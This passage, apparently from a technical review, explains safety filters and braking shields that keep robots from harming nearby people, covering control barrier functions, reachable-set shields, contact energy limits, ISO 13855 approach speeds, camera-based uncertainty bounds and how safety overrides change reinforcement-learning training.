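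The formula for v slows the robot just as much when it moves away from the wall as when it moves toward it, so a robot near a limit has difficulty leaving. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reshapes an action only if it would bring the robot closer to the limit. In simulation, this made learning significantly faster. The method keeps the original guarantee only if the models of the robot and the constraints are perfect.

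### When the obstacle moves

Unlike a wall, a person can walk towards the robot, which shrinks h even if the robot does nothing, so the filter also has to account for how fast the person is moving. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated robot that had to reach a target among ten moving obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 runs when the obstacles moved in circles.

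| Top speed of the obstacles | Exact velocity known | Velocity estimated from positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Same as the robot's | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| One and a half times the robot's | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The failures include both collisions and runs in which the robot was too slow. Even with perfect information, the robot still had collisions once the obstacles were as fast as it was. These collisions happened when several constraints applied at once and no action satisfied them all. The positions used for the estimates contained small random errors, as a real sensor's would.

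Derajić and colleagues build the person's possible movements into h itself. They assume that a pedestrian walks at a constant speed and turns by at most about 20 degrees a second. They then calculate whether the robot could still avoid the pedestrian in the worst case, for every relative position, heading and walking speed. They train a small neural network on the result, and the program combines the values for all nearby pedestrians into one h, which depends mostly on the most dangerous pedestrian.

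In simulated tests with a ground robot and a drone, this improved the success rate by up to 18% over the strongest rival method. Success still fell as the crowd grew. The researchers suggest this was partly because some pedestrians turned more abruptly than the model allowed. On a real delivery robot, h dipped slightly below zero because of sensor noise and modelling errors, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented a collision. Derajić and colleagues state that their design does not by itself certify safety when the model or the perception is wrong.

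Most of these filters need people's positions as input. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that works from the robot's own camera images and tests it in a simulator with a moving person. This filter doesn't need motion capture, but it depends on what the camera captures.

### Which limits did the filter enforce?

A filter can only enforce the limits programmed into it, so a count of violations means little without a list of those limits. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter called Acc-CBF-QP cut total violations on a real Unitree H1 humanoid from 10.04 per second to 0.80. The filter chooses the acceleration of every joint 400 times a second, while the walking policy issues 40 commands a second. Each filter cycle takes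 about a third of a millisecond.

| Limit | Violations per second, policy alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |
| Collision between the robot's own parts | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10.04** | **0.80** |

The filter did not limit the robot's distance from people or the force of its contact with them. Almost nine-tenths of the original violations were torque violations, and a simple cap on the motor commands would also have removed those. Joint speed, which affects how hard a leg would hit someone, improved much less. In a second version of the filter, which stays close to the policy's intended accelerations instead of its torques, joint-speed violations rose to 1.32 per second.

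On a Kinova Gen3 arm, the filter eliminated violations. In one test, the researchers changed the reference posture that the policy had trained with. The policy alone then pushed a joint past its limit, and the arm shut itself down. With the filter, the joint stayed within its range. These limits protected only the robot.

The humanoid's remaining violations fit the theory, which allows for violations when the filter's model of the robot is wrong. The manufacturer's model and the real H1 differed in weight by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's total. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model as well as they could and used a separate program to estimate the unmodeled forces. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, no violations remained with the filter on.

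The researchers also commanded a simulated H1 to walk very fast. Without the filter, it violated a joint or collision limit after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, it violated none, but every run ended in a fall within 3.1 seconds. Muraccioli and colleagues consider this an improvement because the filter replaced unsafe violations with "physically admissible failures". That is reasonable in an empty laboratory, but a humanoid that stays within its joint limits can still fall on someone.

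On uneven simulated ground, the limits sometimes conflicted, so no action could satisfy them all. The program then either damped the joints or temporarily returned control to the policy with only a torque cap. The filter's guarantee no longer applied in either case.

### Guarantees that assume their conclusion

According to Kim, many published safety guarantees leave out the important step, which is showing that some controller can keep the robot safe. They assume that such a controller exists and then prove that the robot is safe when using it. Kim gives the example of a robot that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with brakes that decelerate it at 1 metre per second squared. Under a theorem that assumes a safe controller, even this robot counts as safe.

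Kim therefore distinguishes a candidate CBF from a valid one. Any smooth function can be a candidate if the states it marks as safe are free of collisions at that moment. To show that it is valid, an engineer has to prove that each of those states has an action that satisfies the condition within the robot's motor limits. For a robot with momentum, the distance to the wall is only a candidate, but that distance minus the braking distance, v²/(2a), is valid because full braking always satisfies the condition.

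Kim also objects that researchers often state a theorem for robots in general but test it on a model that stops the moment its command is zero. Among fixed obstacles, such a robot can always avoid a collision by standing still. In Kim's simulations, the crude position rule worked as well as a CBF, with no collisions, both for a robot of this type and for a three-jointed arm whose joints could change speed instantly. Success on such a model is therefore little evidence that a filter can handle momentum.

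A model that assumes a robot can change speed instantly ignores braking distance, which matters more at higher speeds. A robot that moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within 1.6 cm, so a margin of a few centimetres can cover the error. At 2 metres per second, the same robot needs a metre to stop. The controllers for the TIAGo++ and the delivery robot both used models with this assumption. Their tasks were still harder than Kim's trivial cases, because the people around the robots moved and standing still did not guarantee that a robot would avoid contact.

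### Twenty moving obstacles

Kim also compared filtering a policy's actions with training the policy to be safe. One policy learned from an ordinary reward to cross a simulated crowd. Another lost additional points whenever it broke the CBF condition during training. Kim then tested each policy with and without the same filter in 500 new episodes among 20 moving obstacles.

| Policy | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter |
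|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward with a safety penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter removed almost half of the ordinary policy's collisions, a larger effect than the safety penalty had. The evidence for the penalty is also weaker. Without the filter, there were 19 fewer collisions in 500 episodes with the penalty, which could be chance. With the filter, the difference was only five episodes.

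About one episode in ten still ended in a collision, even though the simulated robot could stop instantly. Kim's explanation is that the constraints for different obstacles can conflict. Suppose a robot is standing in a narrow corridor and a person approaches from each end at 1 metre per second. Let h be the gap to each person, minus a safety margin, and let k be 2 per second. To satisfy the condition for the person on the left, the robot has to move right at a speed of at least

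$$1 - 2h$$

and for the person on the right, it has to move left at the same speed. When both gaps are half a metre, standing still is the only permitted action. At 40 cm, the robot would have to move at 0.2 metres per second in both directions at once. The optimisation problem then has no solution, and the condition no longer tells the robot what to do.

Timing adds to the problem. The theorem assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but the robot in Kim's study chose a new action only every tenth of a second. In that time, a robot and an obstacle closing at 2 metres per second get 20 cm nearer. Kim also mentions rounding errors and differences between the filter's model and the simulation.

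### What a valid guarantee would need

Kim recommends that researchers specify exactly which states they claim are safe, and whether the claim covers continuous time or only the moments when the controller acts. They should also show that each of those states has a permitted action that satisfies all the constraints together and leaves the robot in a state where another permitted action exists. For robots near people, the claim also needs stated limits on walking speed and sensor error.

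Designers who cannot prove all this can make the claimed safe set smaller, cap the robot's speed or choose a gentler α. For simple robots, they can also calculate the largest possible safe set by working backwards from collisions to find and exclude every state in which a collision is unavoidable. The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables that describe the robot. Derajić developed a learned approximation for systems with up to 13 variables, but describes the results as barrier candidates.

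Another approach is to check that a specific backup motion remains available. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three variants of this approach. In the corridor, a filter can guarantee at most that the robot has stopped by the time the two people touch it, because it cannot stop them from walking into the robot. To guarantee this, the filter must verify the braking motion before each move.

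## How does a verified fallback ensure that the robot can stop in time?

A filter that searches for the closest permitted action sometimes finds none, because no action satisfies all its constraints. A **shield** is a safety filter that avoids this problem by allowing an action only after verifying that a safe fallback will remain available. For a robot arm, the fallback is usually braking to a stop. The shield checks this fallback before the arm needs it, which makes it a **verified fallback**.

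Engineers used a related idea, the Simplex architecture, long before neural networks controlled robot arms. A complicated controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a simple, trusted controller takes over before the machine reaches a state where the simple one could not bring it back to safety. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for RL called model predictive shielding, which forecasts safety violations and replaces unsafe actions with safe recovery actions.

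Forecasting is harder when the obstacle is a person. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a shield for a robot arm at a workbench. The shield does not require a prediction of what the person will do next, and it builds on a braking planner that Beckert, Pereira and Althoff published in 2017.

### One cycle of the shield

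The policy chooses a target angle for each of the arm's six joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it makes about 50 checks for each decision by the policy. A cycle works like this:

1. A planner has already computed a smooth motion from the arm's current position to the policy's target. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of it.
2. To the end of that short step, the shield attaches a complete braking motion, which Thumm and Althoff call a **failsafe trajectory**.
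3. It calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be between now and the moment the arm comes to rest.
4. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the short step, and the shield stores the new braking motion. If they could overlap, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

After a rejection, the shield keeps checking plans. As soon as one passes, the arm speeds up, even if it was halfway through braking.

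The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so the shield doesn't have to search for an escape route. The acceleration limits for emergency braking are also much higher than those for normal work, which are kept low to spare the joints. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second would need about 1.1 seconds to stop under the normal limits, but about 0.23 seconds under the emergency limits.

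### Everywhere the person could be

The **reachable set** of a person contains every position they could be in within a given time, under stated limits on how they move. To compute it quickly, the shield surrounds each body part with a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and lets the capsule swell as fast as the person could move. In simplified form, its radius t seconds from now is

$$r(t) = r_0 + \delta + v_h\,(t + t_d)$$

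where r₀ is the radius of the body part, δ is the largest possible measurement error, v_h is the person's top speed and t_d is the age of the measurement. Suppose a forearm has a radius of 5 cm, the error is at most 2 cm, the measurement is 0.05 seconds old and the top speed is 1.6 metres per second. After 0.2 seconds the radius is 47 cm. The forearm could be anywhere in a region almost a metre thick.

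The capsules around the arm are much tighter because the shield is given the planned motion. To check for a collision, it compares the distance between the centre lines of two capsules with the sum of their radii. On a laptop, a full check took half a millisecond on average, well within the 4 milliseconds available.

Nobody can compute an exact reachable set for most systems, so the shield uses a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. The arm may stop unnecessarily as a result, but the shield won't miss a possible collision.

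### Why the arm always has a way to stop

The proof is by induction, which means showing that something is true at the start and stays true after each step. The arm starts at rest, and its fallback is to stay there. Suppose the arm has a verified braking motion at the start of some cycle. If the new plan passes the check, the arm takes one safe step and has a new braking motion ready. If the plan fails, the arm follows the braking motion it already had. Either way, it begins the next cycle at rest or with a verified way to come to rest. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle for as long as the shield runs.

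The stored braking motion stays valid after the person moves, because the shield checked it against every position the person could reach before the arm stopped.

This argument holds for any policy. The arm would still stop in time if the policy were untrained or output random targets while exploring. In the corridor described earlier, a robot with such a shield would stop before either person reached it.

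The proof covers the time until the arm is at rest. After that, a person can still walk into it.

### How much room a stop needs

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.05 seconds. The separation formula for speed and separation monitoring gives these distances, without any margin for measurement errors.

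| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Delay plus braking time | 0.25 s | 0.15 s |
| Distance the person covers | 40 cm | 24 cm |
| Distance the robot covers | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| **Separation needed** | **55 cm** | **29 cm** |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the distance it travels before stopping by two thirds, but most of the reduction in the required separation comes from giving the person less time to get closer.

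In each 4-millisecond cycle of the shield, the faster robot and the person get about 1 cm closer, so the shield needs a gap of just over 56 cm to approve another step at full speed. If the gap is 60 cm at the first check, the shield approves that step and the next three, which bring the gap down to 55.8 cm. It then rejects the fifth step, and the robot brakes. If the person keeps walking at full speed, the robot stops with 8 millimetres to spare.

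This is much less cautious than a fixed stop zone, because the robot can work at full speed until the last moment at which it could still stop. The margin is thin, so an error of a few centimetres in the person's position, or a tenth of a second in the delay, would break the guarantee unless the designer has allowed for it.

### Two speeds for the same person

Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. The successor to their shield, described below, uses 1.6. Both papers cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which gives 2 metres per second for reaching with a hand or arm and 1.6 for walking.

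Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, explains how to choose between the two speeds. Designers start with 2 metres per second. If that gives a separation of more than 50 cm, they may use 1.6 metres per second instead, but the separation must still be at least 50 cm. This is presumably because people can reach quickly only as far as their arms extend, and have to walk the rest.

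Under this rule, the 55 cm in the example is acceptable, because the higher speed gives 65 cm and the designer may switch to the lower speed. The 29 cm is too short, because the higher speed gives 35 cm, which is under the threshold, so the designer has to use the higher speed. A shield's assumption of 1.6 metres per second for every body part is therefore least conservative at close range, where a hand is the body part most likely to reach the robot.

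Neither value covers a child who runs into the kitchen. The current edition of ISO 13855 applies only to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2024). The edition that both papers cite also excludes these faster approaches, according to its summary (ISO, 2010). A designer can have the shield assume a higher approach speed without invalidating the proof, but the robot will then stop more often.

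### The 2022 simulation

Thumm and Althoff tested their shield only in simulation, with neural networks tiny by current standards. A simulated person walked up to a table and worked there with a wrench, while a robot arm mounted on the table had to reach random target positions. The person's movements came from a single motion-capture recording, which the researchers shifted by up to 20 cm in space and up to a second in time between runs. The policy received the positions of the person's wrists and head, and it lost a point for every step until it reached the target.

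The arm had a dangerous collision with the person in about 20% of runs without the shield and in none with it. Both versions ended up reaching the target about 65% of the time, although the unprotected one learned slightly faster. Thumm and Althoff also tried giving the unprotected learner a large penalty for collisions and letting it act up to 250 times a second, but neither helped.

The 35% of shielded runs that failed were mostly harmless. In about 10% of all runs, the simulated person walked into the arm after it had stopped. In the other 25%, the arm ran out of time, usually because the person was standing between it and the target.

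The absence of dangerous collisions mainly confirms that the software did what the proof describes, because the simulation met the proof's conditions and the program knew exactly where the person was. The equal success rates are more informative, since they suggest that constant checking didn't hinder the arm much in this task.

In a second experiment, the person was directly in the arm's way, so the arm had to go round them or wait until they left. The unprotected learner hit the person in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs later, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded learner found a way round. A collision ended the run, so the unprotected learner had little chance to explore beyond the person. The shield let the run continue, which is one way it can change what a robot learns.

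### Slowing down instead of stopping

A robot that must be at rest before any possible contact spends much of its time waiting. Thumm and colleagues addressed this with SARA shield, which enforces the contact energy limits described earlier. SARA stands for "safe autonomous human-robot collaboration through reachability analysis". It runs the same cycle as the 2022 shield but accepts more plans. For every part of the arm, every part of the body and every moment until the arm stops, one of three conditions must hold:

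- The arm and the body part cannot touch.
- They could touch, but the body part would be free to move away, and the arm's energy is below the limit for such a contact.
- The arm could clamp the body part, but its energy is below the limit for clamping.

The difficult part is recognising possible clamping before it happens. SARA shield first treats clamping as possible whenever a body part could reach both the arm and a fixed surface, or two parts of the arm. It then rules out the harmless cases. An arm can't clamp a hand against a table if the gap stays wider than the hand, or if the whole arm segment is moving away from the table. The check must cover the whole segment, not just its closest point, because a turning segment can have one end moving away while the other closes in.

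For the width of each body part, the shield uses a measurement that only 5% of people exceed, and somebody has to notify it if a particularly large person is nearby. It treats two hands lying on top of each other as one thicker body part with the lower of their two energy limits.

### How much work the robot still gets done

Thumm and colleagues compared SARA shield with other safety rules on the workbench recordings mentioned earlier. The table shows how far the arm got along its trajectory with a blunt tool, compared with an arm that ignored people. The last column shows which rules are provably safe under the study's assumptions.

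| Safety rule | Share of the motion completed | Provably safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% | Yes |
| Keep to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Set the speed from the arm's effective mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
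| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The method based on effective mass comes close, but it assumes the person stands still. Most of SARA shield's advantage over the 2022 rule comes from allowing gentle contact, which raises the figure from 59.2% to 82.3%. Recognising when clamping is impossible adds the other ten points.

This comparison did not include a learned policy. The arm followed a set path between two positions on the table. The researchers had also recorded the people working beside a stationary robot, so the people had no reason to flinch, wait or reach around a moving arm.

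The researchers then ran both shields on a real arm while someone did the same jobs next to it. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the unrestricted motion and the 2022 rule 55.9%. These figures are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that the result doesn't change much when the person can see the arm moving. The comparison measures speed, not how comfortable people were with an arm that slowed down only slightly as it passed them.

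### Hitting a sensor and a pendulum

Thumm and colleagues tested whether the energy limits held on the real arm by having it hit objects rather than people. They used a force sensor for clamping and a pendulum for free contact.

The force sensor imitates the stiffness of different body parts. The researchers configured the shield for a hand, forearm, upper arm, chest or face at the sensor's location, then let the arm press on the sensor with four differently shaped tools. They took five measurements for each combination, 100 in all, and none exceeded the permitted peak force. The shield limits only this first peak. A separate program used another force sensor on the arm to detect the contact and react within a tenth of a second, so that the arm didn't keep squeezing.

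The pendulum showed how much energy the arm passes to something that can swing away. Thumm and colleagues measured how high it rose after each hit and calculated the energy from

$$E = m\,g\,\Delta z$$

where m is the pendulum's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and Δz is the height gained. They set the shield to limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and used pendulums of about 1 to 6 kg. At 0.7 joules, a 4 kg pendulum rises less than 2 cm. Every measured value was below the limit.

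The result is reassuring about the energy that reaches a free body part, but it is weaker evidence about the arm's energy. A pendulum absorbs all of the arm's energy only if the two have the same effective mass and bounce off each other perfectly. At higher speeds, the pendulum received much less energy than the limit. Thumm and colleagues suspect that the bounce was imperfect, which would mean that some of the energy went into the materials instead of the swing.

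In both tests, the researchers also gave the shield the body part's position, so the robot did not have to find the person. The tests therefore show only how the arm behaves when a hand's position is already known.

Other groups have begun to use SARA's limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compares a factory robot's recorded motions with those limits. The robot's peak energy was 0.295 joules, about 60% of the limit for a blunt contact with a hand. The analysis covers the hands, arms and chest, which the researchers considered most exposed. Leaving out the head may be reasonable in that factory, but not in a home where the robot works next to someone sitting at a table, because the same energy would be more than twice the limit for a face.

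### Braking along the policy's own path

A fallback can keep people safe and still make the task fail, for example by pushing the arm into a position that wasn't in the policy's training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with policies that learned by copying human demonstrations instead of by RL. These policies output several future actions at once. The researchers' program turns the actions into a continuous path, and the shield may slow or stop the arm on that path but never push it off. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

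On a real arm, the policies sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand and brought a fork to a mouth. Average success was about 80% both with and without the shield. Without it, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, meaning that it was moving too fast for how soon it could have touched someone. This doesn't imply a collision, but no run was safe from start to finish. With the shield, the researchers measured no violations.

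In the sorting task, a filter based on a control barrier function succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for braking on the path. The filter steered the arm away from the person's hand, and the policy often couldn't return it to its path. This was one filter in one task, and a policy trained together with such a filter might do better. But the result shows that braking has a practical advantage apart from the proof, because the policy can continue from where the arm stopped.

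The feeding task had a strict energy limit of 0.001 joules because the fork might hit an eye. An arm with the 4.261 kg effective mass used earlier could move no faster than about 2 cm per second under that limit. The policy succeeded in 63% of runs with a printed face that had a hole for the mouth. Römer and colleagues also fed a real person, but only as a demonstration, without measuring the results.

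### From motion capture to cameras

All these guarantees need a limit on the error in the body's measured position, which motion capture provides in the laboratory. Thumm and colleagues point out that laser scanners and depth cameras could replace motion capture. But if a camera mistakes a person for a coat, its error has no useful limit, and the shield will check the wrong capsules and approve the plan.

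Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tried to replace the fixed error limit with a statistical one. Their program estimates the positions of 13 body joints from camera images, uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds, and surrounds each predicted joint with a sphere. It sets the size of the spheres using **conformal prediction**, a method based on past errors. The researchers ran the program on recordings it had not trained on and measured its errors relative to its own uncertainty estimates. They then enlarged the spheres until 99.99% of those errors would have fallen inside.

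The resulting regions were typically 7.6 times smaller in volume than if the program had assumed people could move in any direction at 2 metres per second. Smaller regions let the robot work closer to people. On new recordings, joints lay outside their spheres 0.016% of the time, above the researchers' target of 0.01%.

Most of these errors are harmless because the person is nowhere near the robot. To estimate how often one would lead to a dangerous contact, the researchers multiplied three numbers:

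$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = N \times P(F) \times P(D \mid F)$$

N is the number of checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one check every 4 milliseconds. P(F) is the chance that a prediction is wrong, and P(D | F) is the chance that a wrong prediction leads to a dangerous contact. The estimate of P(D | F) comes from replaying the wrong predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm, which produced four dangerous contacts. With 99.999% confidence, the rate of dangerous contacts is below 0.95 per million hours. That is just under the limit for performance level d, which designers commonly aim for with such robots.

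That figure is remarkable for a camera and a neural network, but it depends heavily on the test conditions. The person could be anywhere within 10 metres and was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. Someone who works beside the arm all the time would be exposed about 26 times as much. If the risk rose in proportion, the rate would be about 25 per million hours, far above the limit. The test recordings all show the same person, and the researchers removed any movement faster than 2 metres per second.

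Thumm, Frei and colleagues also call the figure "necessary but not sufficient" for certification, partly because their system has no second channel. When an image looks unfamiliar, the program briefly reuses its previous prediction. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover reused predictions.

On a real arm with one depth camera, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, though the researchers don't say how many tests they ran. They assumed that exactly one person is present throughout and did not address people entering or leaving, which they left to future work, although a child running in is the most important case in a home.

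A complete camera failure is easier to handle than a missed detection. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid with a depth camera on its head and a rule that triggers a protective stop whenever the camera disconnects. The camera isn't certified for safety, so the designers made sure that no safety rule depends on its accuracy. But the stop won't trigger if the camera stays connected and fails to detect someone.

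### When the robot's base moves

The safety guarantee also depends on how closely the arm follows its planned motion. The 2022 proof assumes that the arm follows it exactly, while SARA shield allows for a known maximum error. SARA shield also needs a map of every surface against which the arm could clamp someone. A factory can usually provide this map, but in a kitchen it can become outdated when furniture moves.

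Both shields protect people near an arm with a fixed base, and Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids and mobile robots with arms to future work. A fixed arm is an unusually convenient case because its position is known to within millimetres and it can brake hard without falling over. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that safety methods for robot arms often rely on such features, including braking manoeuvres and a known chain of joints, instead of general tools that would work on any machine.

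On a wheeled robot, the base has to stop as well as the arm. Suppose the robot in the earlier example can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, because braking harder would tip it over or spill the tea. At 1 metre per second, it needs 1.18 metres of separation instead of 0.55 metres. A wet floor or a heavy load can lengthen the stop further. If the cameras are on the robot, errors in its estimate of its own movement also add to the error in the person's estimated position. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a separation formula for mobile machines that adds the machine's travel to the person's, but the designer still has to know the stopping time.

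Tests on mobile robots have so far relied more on measured distances than on verified stops. In *GenerativeMPC* (2026), a two-armed robot on wheels uses a vision-language model to recognise when an obstacle is a person, then lowers its top speed from 0.25 to 0.10 metres per second and steers around them. The centre of its base stayed about 88 cm from a stationary person on average, and above the chosen threshold of 78 cm in every trial. The trip took 46 seconds instead of 32. The robot keeps its distance because its planner penalises close passes, but the planner does not rule them out. The lower speed limit takes effect only if the model recognises the person.

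Humanoids are harder still, because their stopping time depends on where they are in their stride and on how the balancing policy reacts. They could also fall when they stop, so braking may not be a safe fallback. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses it. The researchers could base the separation only on the longest stop they had measured, and they don't present the result as certified. They also had to restrict the robot's route and speed, because it could be walking towards the curtain as a person approached from the other side. Exact reachable sets are impractical for a machine with so many joints, so *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to estimate whether the robot can still stop safely.

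## How does learning change when a safety layer can overrule the robot?

A safety layer can protect people no matter how bad the robot's policy is. If the policy is still being trained, the layer also changes the training data. When the layer overrules the robot, the robot carries out a different action from the one it proposed, and the training program has to account for the difference.

### Replace, project or mask

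*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 studies with hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how the safety layer overrules the learner. Suppose a wheeled robot can drive at any speed from −1 (full reverse) to 1 metre per second. When someone is standing in front of it, the layer accepts only speeds from −1 to 0.2, so it overrules the policy if the policy outputs 0.8.

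- **Replacement** discards the 0.8 and substitutes either a fixed fallback, such as braking to zero, or a random speed from the safe range. The braking shields described earlier work this way.
- **Projection** changes the 0.8 to the nearest safe speed, 0.2, as filters with control barrier functions (CBFs) usually do.
- **Masking** removes the unsafe speeds before the policy chooses. If the robot picks from a short list, such as "forward", "left" and "stop", the program simply deletes the unsafe entries.

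Masking is harder with a continuous range of speeds. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole output range to fit inside the safe one:

$$\tilde{a} = l + (u - l)\,\frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

where a is the policy's output, a_min and a_max are the ends of its full range, and l and u are the ends of the safe range. The two ranges must have the same centre, so in the example the program can use only speeds from −0.2 to 0.2. An output of 0.8 becomes 0.16, which is fine, but full reverse becomes −0.2, although backing away quickly was safe. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to safe sets with more general shapes.

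The method used to replace unsafe actions also affects what the robot practises. If an untrained policy outputs speeds at random, 40% of them are above the safe limit of 0.2. Projection changes these to exactly 0.2, so the robot gets much of its practice at the edge of the safe range. A braking fallback changes them to stops, and random replacement spreads them evenly across the safe range.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone, with five learning algorithms. All three prevented every violation, while the algorithms without a safety layer still broke the limits after training had settled. On the drone task, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Projection sometimes found no solution because of rounding errors. It also tended to leave the drone near the limit, with few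 safe actions for the next step. These early tests involved no people or moving obstacles, and replacement was not always the best method in later studies.

### One overruled step, four possible records

Reinforcement learning improves a policy using records of the situation, the action, the reward and what happened next. Suppose a person is a metre ahead of the robot. The policy proposes "forward", the safety layer brakes instead, and the robot loses 0.01 points for the time this takes. The program can record this step in four ways.

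| Stored action | Stored reward | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.01 | Proposing "forward" here wastes a moment |
| Forward | −0.01 minus a penalty | Proposing "forward" here is a mistake |
| Brake | −0.01 | What braking does, but nothing about "forward" |
| Both, as two records | Penalty only on "forward" | "Forward" is a mistake, and what braking does |

The first record is accurate only if the robot has a shield. A policy trained on such records has no incentive to stop by itself, and could learn to keep proposing "forward" until the person leaves, relying on the shield to stop the robot.

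When the safety layer overrules the robot, the training record can store the safety layer's action as if the policy had chosen it. This correctly matches the action to its result, but on-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every stored action. If the policy almost never brakes, a record that credits it with braking can distort the update. Off-policy algorithms handle such records better because they can learn from another controller's choices.

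In the drone task, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the unprotected algorithms. Storing the safe action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because replacement tends to change the policy's proposed action more than projection does.

With projection, a fixed penalty still leaves out useful information. In the example, proposals of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0.2 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that 0.3 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this **action aliasing**. It matters most when the program treats the filter as part of the policy and calculates how a small change in the proposal would affect the result. Above 0.2, a small change has no effect,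 so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the proposal.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The correction is 0.1 for the first proposal and 0.7 for the second. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did less harm when the program treated the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. But with suitable penalties, building the filter into the policy worked as well or better in a range of tasks.

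### Fewer emergency stops

Even when every override is safe, sudden braking can be unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the robot. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to make such stops rarer. They first tested a fixed penalty for each intervention in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the safety layer intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else and did its task badly.

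They then added a second check. A braking shield verifies only the next few milliseconds of motion plus a stop, so an action can pass at first and still end in an emergency stop halfway through. The new program checks the whole action, followed by braking, before the robot starts. If the robot could meet a person or obstacle on the way, the program changes the action in one of two ways:

- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions until one passes the check. If none does after a set number of attempts, the robot uses a neutral action, such as staying where it is.
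- **Proactive projection** looks for the furthest point the robot can safely reach on a straight line towards its intended position. If the motion to that point fails the check, the program shortens it.

The original shield keeps running underneath, so a mistake in the new layer can cause an unnecessary stop but not an unsafe motion.

In the main test, a simulated six-jointed arm had to reach a target near a person, whose movements came from recordings. With the shield alone, the arm did the task well, but the shield intervened in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. The two new methods, replacement and projection, each cut the overall rate to about 0.25%, or one intervention instead of ten over a full run of 400 steps. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. Thumm and colleagues measured performance by total reward, not by the share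 of targets reached. They report no safety violations for the shielded policies.

Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained RL, keeping the shield on and counting each intervention as a cost. Even after exhaustive tuning, no policy both performed well and reduced interventions. They attribute this to the task's complexity. The policy's inputs may also have mattered, because they included the distance to the person's head but not to the hands. The proactive methods could use the shield's model of the person's possible movements.

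The results were different in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Projection reduced interventions much more than replacement, which searched at random and often failed to find a safe action. Constrained RL helped with the rule against touching the wrong button, which the shield did not cover. A button could become wrong while the robot was already touching it, so stopping did not prevent violations.

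Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real arm. In their video, the new methods let the arm move away from the person more smoothly, with fewer interventions. But we can't tell from simulations with recorded people, or from reward curves, whether someone working beside the arm would find it less startling.

### Does a safeguard limit what the robot can learn?

Many researchers have assumed that filtering during training leaves the robot with a worse policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen if the filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only when the action would make it impossible to guarantee safety from then on. The argument has three steps:

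1. To the training program, a robot with a fixed filter is just another robot. An algorithm that would normally settle on a best policy still does so.
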